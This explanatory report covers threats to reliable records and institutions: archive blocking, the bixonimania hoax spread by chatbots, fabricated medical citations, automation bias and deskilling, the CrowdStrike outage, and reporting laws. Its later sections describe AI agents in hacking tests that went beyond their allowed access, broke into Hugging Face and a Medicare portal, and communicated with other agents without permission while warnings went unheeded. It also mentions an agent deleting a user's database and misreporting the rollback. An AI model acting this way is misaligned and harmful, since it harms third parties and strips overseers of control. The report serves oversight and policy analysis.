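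Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive instead of paying for them. The New York Times, which is suing AI companies over the use of its work, gives this as its reason for blocking the Archive. Gadget Review's *Why 340+ News Outlets Are Blocking History* quotes the chief technology officer of the Baltimore Banner, who worried instead that ChatGPT might not credit the paper for a story it found in the Wayback Machine. The article also says that no publisher has confirmed that AI companies are scraping its articles through the Archive.

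Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, replies that the Archive already has controls against automated abuse and large-scale extraction (Fortune, 2026). The Internet Archive also cites an analysis by its own data scientist, Sawood Alam, which found that the Wayback Machine had preserved about 15 per cent of pages that had otherwise vanished from the web. This supports the Archive's claim to be useful, but about 85 per cent of those pages were missing from the Wayback Machine. The blocks therefore add to gaps in the public record of the web that were already large.

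People at news companies decided to keep the Archive out, and AI made that decision more likely by giving old articles new commercial value. A publisher can still keep its own archive, but that is a poor substitute in a dispute about whether the publisher changed a story. The harm will take time to appear, because few people look for an old version of a local news report until a court case or an inquiry depends on it.

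### An invented disease in the medical literature

A record can also survive intact and be wrong. In 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania to show her students how information reaches a chatbot. Its supposed symptoms were sore eyes and dark or pink eyelids, and its supposed cause was blue light from screens. The claim spread as follows:

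1. **March 2024.** Her team began to publish blog posts about bixonimania on the website Medium.
2. **April and May 2024.** The team posted two fake studies on a preprint server, where researchers share papers before anyone has reviewed them.
3. **April 2024.** Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms matched it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.
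4. **November 2024.** Three dermatologists in India cited the second preprint in a peer-reviewed study of dark circles under the eyes.
5. **March 2026.** The journal, Cureus, retracted their study.

Anyone who opened the preprints should have noticed the hoax. The lead author's name translates roughly as "the lying loser", his university does not exist, and the text states that the whole paper is made up. The acknowledgements thank colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström says she had expected some kind of filter to keep the preprints out of chatbot answers.

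Osmanovic Thunström explains the result mainly through Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use to train language models. But developers usually need months to train and release a model, and chatbots were describing bixonimania within weeks, so the earliest answers probably came from web searches. If so, a false page can mislead people before any model has been trained on it. Some of the answers were responses to direct questions about bixonimania. When she gave only symptoms, the chatbot first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested the fake disease after she had ruled those out.

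The dermatologists' paper, *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), examined 250 patients with a real condition. It mentions bixonimania in one sentence of the discussion, which calls it "an emerging form" of that condition and says research into the mechanism is under way. The patient data do not depend on it. But the disease now appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and Osmanovic Thunström believes this made chatbots treat it as better established, though she gives no measurement of the effect.

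Nobody has shown that the dermatologists learned of the disease from a chatbot. Their reference list gives the preprint's web address, which they could have found with an ordinary search. The journal's notice, *Retraction* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2026), attributes the retraction to three irrelevant references, one of them to a fictitious disease, and does not mention AI. The dermatologists disagreed with the retraction. AI spread the false claim to chatbot users, but its part in the published paper remains unknown.

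The journal issued the correction after 16 months, eight days before *Nature* published an article about the experiment. The preprint server has since taken down both fake studies. At least one is still in the Wayback Machine, so the evidence of how the hoax worked now depends partly on the archive that news publishers are blocking.

### Invented references

Bixonimania was made up, but the preprint that the dermatologists cited did exist. Language models can also cite papers that nobody wrote, giving a plausible title, a real journal and the names of real researchers. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues measured how often such references appear in medical papers and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026.

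Their AI-assisted system checked 97.1 million references in about 2.5 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports that it found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. That is only one reference in 24,000, but the rate rose quickly. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives these figures:

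| Period | Papers with at least one invented reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

A random sample of 100 papers from early 2026 would have about a 30 per cent chance of including at least one with an invented reference. Invented references matter most in review articles, which doctors use to learn what many studies found together. Topaz and colleagues found that the rate in reviews was 57 per cent higher than in other papers. Some papers with invented references have already been cited, and material from them has reached systematic reviews that inform treatment.

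AI probably explains much of the increase, but the audit could not establish the cause. Practical Neurology lists three possibilities that Topaz and colleagues mention: careless use of AI tools, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake or low-quality papers and may use AI themselves. The timing partly supports the AI explanation, but the rate stayed flat throughout 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and began to rise steeply only in mid-2024. The delay makes sense if researchers adopted the tools gradually and their papers then took months to appear.

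The true number of invented references is probably higher than 4,046. The audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, and many invented ones may be among those. It also tested how many of the flagged references were really invented, but not how many invented references it had missed. If it found only half of them, the papers it checked would contain about 8,000. Ella Flemyng, who heads research integrity at the medical review organisation Cochrane, considers the findings serious but says the description of the method lacks considerable detail.

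The harm an invented reference does depends on what it supports. In one paper 18 of the 30 references appeared to be invented, which leaves little reason to trust anything in it. But 91 per cent of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, and Topaz thinks many of these were honest mistakes by people who did not check what an AI tool had given them. He favours correcting such papers, and retracting those where the invented references are central to the conclusions. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, want every affected paper retracted because authors are responsible for everything in their papers.

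At the time of the audit, publishers had corrected or retracted about 45 of the affected papers and had done neither for the other 98.4 per cent. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, thinks the audit found only the easiest cases. He is more concerned about references to real papers that an AI tool has described wrongly, because nobody can yet detect them reliably.

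### Safeguards for each kind of loss

| Loss | AI's part in it | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| G-Drive files | None, an analogy only | A copy in another city |
| Lemkin's database | Caused by an AI agent | No permission to delete, and a copy beyond the agent's reach |
| Missing copies of news pages | Made more likely by publishers' fear of AI scraping | Access for archives, with limits on bulk copying |
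| Invented references | Probably made much more common by AI | An automatic check before peer review |
| Bixonimania in chatbot answers | Spread by AI, invented by people | Checks on the source itself |
| Bixonimania in a journal | Not established | Authors and reviewers who open the source |

Topaz and colleagues recommend that publishers check references automatically before they send a paper to reviewers. Software can look up each title in a database and flag those it cannot find. An editor then has to examine the flagged titles, because a misspelt title also produces no match. This would catch many invented references with little effort. But the check would have missed the bixonimania reference, which led to a real page on a preprint server.

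Extra copies protect against data loss, but where they are kept matters more than how many there are. Suppose each disk has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a given year. If two disks fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 10,000. If they are in the same room, and there is a 1 in 500 chance that a fire destroys the room that year, the chance of losing both rises to about 1 in 476. Moving one disk to another city would greatly reduce this risk, whereas adding a third disk to the room would barely help because the fire would destroy it too.

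Asia Business Daily's *Redundancy Not Implemented in Cloud Environment* argues that an identical "twin" system in another region could have kept the Korean services running. A twin would protect against a fire, but one that copies every change immediately would also copy an agent's mistaken deletion. An institution therefore also needs an older copy, preferably offline, where no program can reach it. If staff make that copy every night, a deletion destroys at most a day's work.

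Institutions that keep backup copies also have to practise restoring them. A copy may be incomplete or unreadable, or need a machine that no longer exists. Lemkin found out whether his rollback worked only after the deletion, when the agent had already given him the wrong answer. A hospital or a court should know beforehand whether it can restore its records and how many hours that takes.

### Fingerprints and append-only logs

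A backup is of little use in a dispute if each side suspects the other of having altered its copy. Cryptographic fingerprints can settle this. They are the same hashes that cameras use to sign images, and anyone can compute one from any file. Suppose a file contains a single character, the number of safety tests that a dam has failed. Someone changes it from 1 to 2. With SHA-256, a widely used method, the fingerprints begin as follows:

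| Content of the file | First 16 of the fingerprint's 64 characters |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273ff34fce1 |
| 2 | d4735e3a265e16ee |

A file's digital fingerprint is a short code computed from its contents. Changing one digit in a 1,000-page report produces a fingerprint with no visible resemblance to the original one, and nobody knows a practical way to write a different file with the same fingerprint. An inspector who records the fingerprint of a dam operator's report in March can therefore check in September whether the operator has changed the report. She has to keep the fingerprint somewhere the operator can't reach, or the operator could replace both the report and the fingerprint.

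An append-only log extends this to a series of records. People can add entries but are not supposed to change or remove old ones, and fingerprints reveal it if they do:

- The first fingerprint covers the first record.
- The second covers the second record together with the first fingerprint.
- The third covers the third record together with the second fingerprint, and so on.

If someone later alters the first record, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later fingerprint. Whoever runs the log could recalculate them all and present a consistent new version, but an outsider who kept a copy of an earlier fingerprint would see that it no longer matches. The protection therefore depends on several parties, such as an agency, a newspaper and a university, each keeping the latest fingerprint. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to detect wrongly issued website certificates.

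Fingerprints can help identify lost files, but they cannot restore them. If Korean officials had kept, in another city, the name and fingerprint of every file on G-Drive, they would have known exactly what the fire destroyed.

A fingerprint also proves only that a record is unchanged, so an exact copy of the false bixonimania preprint would pass the test. A log can give some help with false records by keeping the error and attaching the correction to it. Topaz and colleagues similarly ask indexing services to add warnings that stay attached to a paper's record. Someone still has to discover the error first, which took a journal 16 months in the case of bixonimania, even though the preprint itself stated that it was made up.

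## Lost skills and shared failures where people depend on automated systems

Intact records are of limited use to people who can't judge a situation when their software is wrong or unavailable. A nurse may follow a warning system when it is wrong, or lose some of her ability to assess patients because the system usually does it for her. If many hospitals use the same system, its errors or outages may affect them all on the same day.

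### Nurses and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested how an AI early-warning tool changed nurses' judgement. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they report giving 10 historical intensive-care cases to 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Participants rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10, and did well if they gave high ratings to patients with an emergency and low ratings to the others.

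The tool came in four versions. One gave no AI help, one showed the predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, one marked important vital signs, and one did both. Compared with having no AI help, participants did 53 to 67 per cent better when the predictions were most accurate and 96 to 120 per cent worse when they were most misleading. Adding the marked vital signs to the predictions made no significant difference.

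The score can fall by more than 100 per cent because it depends on the gap between people's ratings of the two groups of patients. Suppose a nurse without AI gives emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, a gap of 3 points. A 60 per cent improvement would widen the gap to 4.8 points. A 100 per cent fall would reduce it to zero, and a 120 per cent fall would make it −0.6, meaning she would worry more about the patients who were in no danger than about the emergency patients.

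Average scores can hide this. If nine in ten of an AI tool's predictions raised nurses' performance by 60 per cent and the tenth lowered it by 108 per cent, their average performance would still be 43 per cent better than without AI. A hospital that looked only at the average would buy the tool, although its nurses would do slightly worse on a tenth of patients than if they had given everyone the same rating.

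The result is an example of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong. That evidence was on the chart, and nurses without AI easily handled some of the cases that the algorithm got wrong. A follow-up analysis by Morey, Rayo and Woods suggests that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers don't think the participants were lazy or had decided to leave the work to the machine. Most participants were students, however, and no real patient depended on their ratings.

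Experienced staff resist bad advice better than inexperienced staff, but they still follow some of it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms they rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among the least experienced and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among the most experienced. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, a much higher error rate than systems in clinical use have. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it does not measure how often this happens in a clinic.

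A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. In a small British study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers looked at cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it.

Human advisers can cause the same problem. In another experiment in the review, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a human expert or from AI. But a colleague's mistake usually affects only the few people who asked for advice, while a widely used model can repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it.

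### Colonoscopy without the AI

Deskilling is the loss of a human ability through reliance on a system that does the work. Unlike automation bias, which affects people while they use a system, deskilling would affect them after the system is gone. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises the best-known evidence, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*.

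In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors then used it on some days and worked without it on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before the software was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards.

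The study is observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 over the same period, so doctors might have missed more because they were tired or hurried. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

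The difference in sex between the two groups does not weaken the result. The later group had more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, which should have raised the detection rate. After adjusting for patients' age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found lower odds of detection after AI was introduced. However, the number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination barely changed.

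A 2026 trial in Norway followed doctors for longer and found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 doctors work first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the share of 5,013 examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
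|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse in the third phase than in the first. This is stronger evidence than the Polish study in some respects, because Pedersen and colleagues planned the comparison in advance and followed the same doctors through all three phases. But they did not randomise the order of the phases, so the less experienced doctors may have improved with practice, which would have hidden a loss of skill. Three of them also did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase.

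The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained nothing from the software, so they may never have come to rely on it. The Norwegian trial was too small to rule out a fall among these doctors from 28 per cent to about 23 per cent, which is almost as large as the fall in Poland.

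### Experiments that remove the help

Randomised experiments can isolate the effect of AI, but most so far have used short, simple tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems. Some had a chatbot that had the answers, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems.

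In the first experiment, people who had lost the chatbot solved 57 per cent of the final problems, compared with 74 per cent for those who never had it. This gap was probably inflated, because the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the early problems, and weak participants could avoid exclusion by using the chatbot. A second experiment with 667 people checked everyone's ability beforehand and found a smaller gap, with 71 per cent solved by those who had lost the chatbot and 77 per cent by those who never had it.

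How people used the chatbot seems to matter. Those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76 per cent, about the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the gap may partly reflect existing differences between the groups. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where people who requested help did worse once that help was removed.

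Other studies found no loss of skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance while they used it, with no detectable decline afterwards. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, people learning to stitch kidney wounds with a surgical robot made each movement themselves, following an expert's movements that AI displayed. They did better than a control group, even in tests without the display.

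None of these experiments shows that trained professionals forget how to do their jobs. Liu and colleagues tested people for about 15 minutes and paid them the same whether or not they solved anything, so participants lost no money by giving up. The results are more relevant to beginners, who may never acquire a skill that older colleagues learned before the software arrived. If so, an institution could still be able to work without the software for years, then lose that ability as its older staff retire.

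### The CrowdStrike outage

Staff's ability to work unaided becomes important when many systems fail together. The failure of 19 July 2024 shows that one supplier's mistake can reach hospitals, airlines and emergency services within minutes, although no faulty AI model was involved in that case.

CrowdStrike, a US security company, sells software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. Shortly after 4 a.m. UTC, it sent customers new detection rules. According to the company's analysis, published that August, one rule compared 21 pieces of data, but the program supplied only 20. When the program looked for the missing one, it read memory it should not have touched, and Windows crashed. Earlier rules had accepted any value in the 21st place, so the mistake had stayed hidden.

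CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million computers had crashed, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many belonged to organisations that other people depended on. Many machines crashed again each time they restarted, so technicians had to go to each one and delete the file by hand.

Alaska's state police warned that many emergency call centres were not working properly and published alternative numbers. Most family doctors' practices in England had trouble with their appointment and records system. The Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham cancelled non-urgent operations and visits. Researchers at the University of California San Diego, who monitor hospital networks from outside, later reported disruption at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals. CrowdStrike disputed their conclusions because the researchers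 had not confirmed the cause with the hospitals.

Apple and Linux computers kept running, as did Windows computers that didn't have CrowdStrike's software or were switched off while the faulty file was available. England's 999 emergency line also worked. Family doctors there used paper records and handwritten prescriptions, which kept part of the service going at a slower pace. Recovery times varied greatly even among airlines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-tracking system could not catch up with the changes, while other large US airlines recovered sooner.

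### Why joint failures become more likely

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail at once because they depend on the same component. If a police force, a fire service and an ambulance service run separate dispatch systems, and each is down 1 per cent of the time independently of the others, all three are down together one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If they move to a shared system that is down only 0.5 per cent of the time, each service has less downtime, but all three are down together 5,000 times as often.

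| | Separate systems | Shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Time each service is down | 88 hours a year | 44 hours a year |
| Time all three are down together | 32 seconds a year | 44 hours a year |

With the shared system, all three services are 5,000 times as likely to be down at once, although each has half as much downtime. Each service's chief would choose the shared system if they compared only their own figures. But it harms coordination, because a police force with a working system can normally take over some calls from an ambulance service without one, and it can't do this when both are down.

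The true increase would be smaller than 5,000-fold because real failures are never fully independent. A storm, for example, could cut the power to all three separate systems. The calculation still shows why a more reliable supplier can make a region less resilient.

A shared AI system can keep running while giving everyone the same wrong answer, which is harder to notice than an outage. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which is meant to warn staff of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that a later check of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. The check covered only one health system, so the model may have done better elsewhere. Doctors see one alert at a time, so none of them could have worked out these rates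 from their own patients.

AI services from competing companies can also fail together. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, made both OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude unavailable to many users for several hours. An office that kept one as a backup for the other could have lost both. Finding out who depended on these services is much harder than it was for CrowdStrike. AI companies publish the times of their outages but not which customers lost something they needed, and an employee's use of a chatbot to summarise incident reports may not appear in any official list of critical systems.

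### What protection costs and whether it works

A fallback can undo most of the damage in the dispatch example if people can use it. If each service can switch to radio and paper successfully nine times out of ten, all three are without any working method only five parts in a million of the time. If nobody has practised and the switch works half the time, the figure is 625 parts in a million. The fallbacks must also be independent, because if all three services switch to the same mobile network, a failure of that network disables every fallback at once.

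Manual drills are the obvious way to keep such a fallback usable, but researchers have rarely measured how much they help. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a set of guidelines for ultrasound staff, recommends that training preserve the ability to scan and interpret without AI, but notes that nobody has yet found direct evidence of deskilling in that profession. The English doctors' use of paper in 2024 shows that a manual fallback can work, but it doesn't show how many rehearsals are needed.

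Drills on real patients also put those patients at risk. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients when they used AI and 36.7 per cent when they did not. If a clinic did every tenth colonoscopy without AI to keep its doctors in practice, it would miss adenomas in about 8 more patients per 1,000. Practising on recorded examinations would avoid this risk but take up staff time.

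An institution that adds a second supplier has to pay for it, connect it to existing records and train people to use it. If their failures were independent, two suppliers that each fail 0.5 per cent of the time would fail together 0.0025 per cent of the time. If both rely on a network that fails 0.1 per cent of the time, they fail together at least 0.1 per cent of the time, which is 40 times as often. An institution should therefore check what both suppliers depend on before paying for the second.

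Releasing updates to a few computers first is much cheaper. After the outage, CrowdStrike said it would introduce new detection rules in stages and give customers more control over when they received them. A staged release could have confined the fault to a small group of machines. But it also delays the update for everyone else, which matters if the new rule is meant to stop an attack already under way.

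Misleading advice needs a different safeguard, because the system giving it appears to be working. Morey, Rayo and Woods recommend Joint Activity Testing. Testers give people a range of difficult cases in which the AI does well, does poorly or fails, and examine each kind separately. Such a test would expose the drop in nurses' performance that the average hides. AI Frontiers acknowledges that the method requires expertise and is slower and more expensive than an automated test of the algorithm alone. The three researchers developed the method themselves. They report that every test found serious weaknesses, but they do not report that patients later fared better in hospitals that used it.

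Training is easier to introduce, but knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course in using AI, but those given suggestions with deliberate errors still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered ones. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done even worse. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy has since agreed on a *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, which covers maintaining competence as well as acquiring it. The curriculum is based on a formal consensus of experts, and its effect on patients still needs testing.

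### The errors that automation prevents

Removing AI to protect human skill would also do harm. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with almost 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. Sánchez notes that cancers which surfaced between screenings were no more common in the AI group, so AI support did not increase the number of missed tumours. The trial did not measure deaths.

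In colonoscopy, the benefit of AI can be compared with the feared loss of skill. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points when doctors use it, as in the 44 trials, and lowers it by 6 points when they don't, as in Poland, a clinic would find more adenomas overall by using AI in more than 43 per cent of its examinations. If the software were unavailable for 0.5 per cent of 100,000 examinations, it would help doctors find adenomas in about 7,960 additional patients, and deskilling would cause them to miss adenomas in about 30.

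Both assumptions are uncertain. Zhou describes a three-month trial at her institution in which AI made no significant difference, and the experienced doctors in Norway did not benefit either. Budzyń and colleagues also say that some earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit, because exposure to AI might already have weakened the performance of doctors in the comparison group. Still, a rare outage could cancel out the benefit only if the benefit were very small.

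People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine that is right. In a trial with 50 doctors that Sánchez reviews, the median score on difficult written cases was 76 per cent for doctors with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74 per cent for those without it. The model alone scored 92 per cent. The trial did not establish why the doctors did not benefit, but requiring a human to approve every decision would not have captured the model's advantage.

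These averages are a better guide for routine screening than for emergencies. A clinic that loses its software for a day can postpone most colonoscopies, but an ambulance dispatcher has to respond to a cardiac arrest immediately, and she can't pass the call to neighbouring services if they have lost the same software. She needs regular practice with the radio and paper even if the software normally makes fewer mistakes than she does.

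## How long the 2026 AI agent incidents stayed unknown to those affected

When CrowdStrike's update failed in 2024, people saw within minutes that their computers had stopped working. The 2026 break-ins by AI agents were harder to notice, and one victim learned what had happened only when the AI company emailed it almost three months later. Four delays can add up: the time it takes to notice the break-in, to work out whose AI did it, for the victim to find out, and for the public to find out. Incident-reporting laws can shorten only some of these delays.

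### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were looking for material that would help them solve their test tasks, and OpenAI had not intended them to have unrestricted internet access.

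Hugging Face noticed the intrusion quickly. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company said it had detected the intrusion earlier that week. It had worked out that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack, but it did not name an operator and was still checking whether customers' data had been affected.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's security staff to investigate suspicious activity by agents inside OpenAI's network. They found login credentials for Hugging Face and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks out this exchange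 as the moment OpenAI discovered it was responsible. The exchange took place on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

Hugging Face had the attacker's traces and OpenAI had its agents' records, but neither company could connect the two until they compared them.

OpenAI had also received earlier signs that its agents were getting out of control:

- **26 May.** Around this date, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and using the internet without permission.
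- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that they did not need to stop it.
- **5 July.** Staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's developer the next day, and resumed the tests on 7 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and says its incident managers did not yet understand how important the messages between agents were. OpenAI missed a warning in May and June, but it was not late in notifying Hugging Face at that point, because the attack had not yet happened.

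Outside researchers checked only part of this account. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, published an analysis on 26 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period covers the attack but leaves out all three warnings and the week in which OpenAI identified its own agents, so the public account of who knew what at OpenAI comes largely from OpenAI itself.

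### The Medicare portal in Australia

Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (still 18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent that had been asked to research medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

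Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice the incident. OpenAI found it while searching the records of billions of earlier agent runs, and had documented it by 12 August. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that this search followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to search the records.

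OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, just under 83 days after the breach. (Counts of 84 days use the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email.) The email went to a public address for reporting security problems, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They began checking the claim after the weekend, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 p.m. that day.

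News of the incident then spread slowly within the government. Services Australia had rated its impact low. The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard of it only on 19 September, nine days after the email. Zimmermann (2026), in *OpenAI breached Australian government site in June, PM Albanese reveals*, reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's public announcement on 23 September, American time.

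| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| **Break-in** | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| **Detection** | By 16 July, by the victim | By 12 August, by OpenAI, up to 54 days later |
| **Attribution** | 20 July, 9 days after the attack began | No further delay, because OpenAI found the break-in in its own records |
| **Notice to the victim** | 20 July, the day OpenAI made the link | 10 September, at least 29 days after OpenAI knew |
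| **Notice to the public** | 16 July for the attack, 21 July for OpenAI's role | 23 September, about two weeks after the email |

Attribution took the longest in the Hugging Face case, while detection took the longest in the Australian case. Comparing only the total delays would hide this difference, which affects the remedy. Better monitoring by AI companies would help with detection, but attribution also requires companies to share what they find.

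Two other AI companies disclosed incidents after similar intervals. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. The earliest incident was in April, at least 91 days before the disclosure. In September, Google confirmed an incident from May, at least 93 days earlier. Both figures run from the incident to the public disclosure, so they do not show how long either company had known or when it told the victims.

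### What nobody could do in the meantime

Services Australia shut the portal within hours of confirming the weakness, more than 88 days after the break-in. The break-in went undetected for up to 54 of those days, OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell the agency, and the agency took between five and six days to respond. An immediate response from the agency would have saved less than a week. If OpenAI had sent the same email on 12 August and the agency had reacted at the same speed, the portal would have been offline by about 18 August, four weeks earlier than it was.

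During those weeks the agency could not repair the portal, search its logs for other intruders or warn offices that ran similar software. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber intelligence agency, could not ask OpenAI what its agent had done, and ministers could not raise the matter with the company. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the government was formally told, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report.

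Hugging Face could defend its own systems, but it could not ask the operator to stop the agents because it did not know who the operator was. OpenAI began shutting down the tests only after the alert of 19 July, the day agents gained further access inside its own network. If the two companies had compared their evidence on 16 July, OpenAI could have stopped the tests three or four days sooner.

The known damage from the Australian delay is small. Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy, and by 18 September Services Australia had found no evidence of altered or deleted data. But nobody could have known this in advance, and a less scrupulous attacker who found the same weakness would not have reported it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the breach was "not super-sophisticated". According to Information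 Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered it without the company's email.

### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

Ordinary data-breach laws usually put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. This does not work when that organisation has noticed nothing and only the AI company knows. Newer laws therefore require AI developers to report certain incidents themselves:

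| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Law** | AI Act, with a voluntary code of practice | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026 | RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 |
| **Trigger** | Serious harm to people, property or fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code also names serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury after the theft or loss of control of a model, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe | Largely the same as in California |
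| **Deadline** | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, and 5 for a cybersecurity breach | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| **Who is told** | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
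| **Hugging Face attack** | Possibly covered | Doubtful | Too early |
| **Medicare breach** | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Too early |

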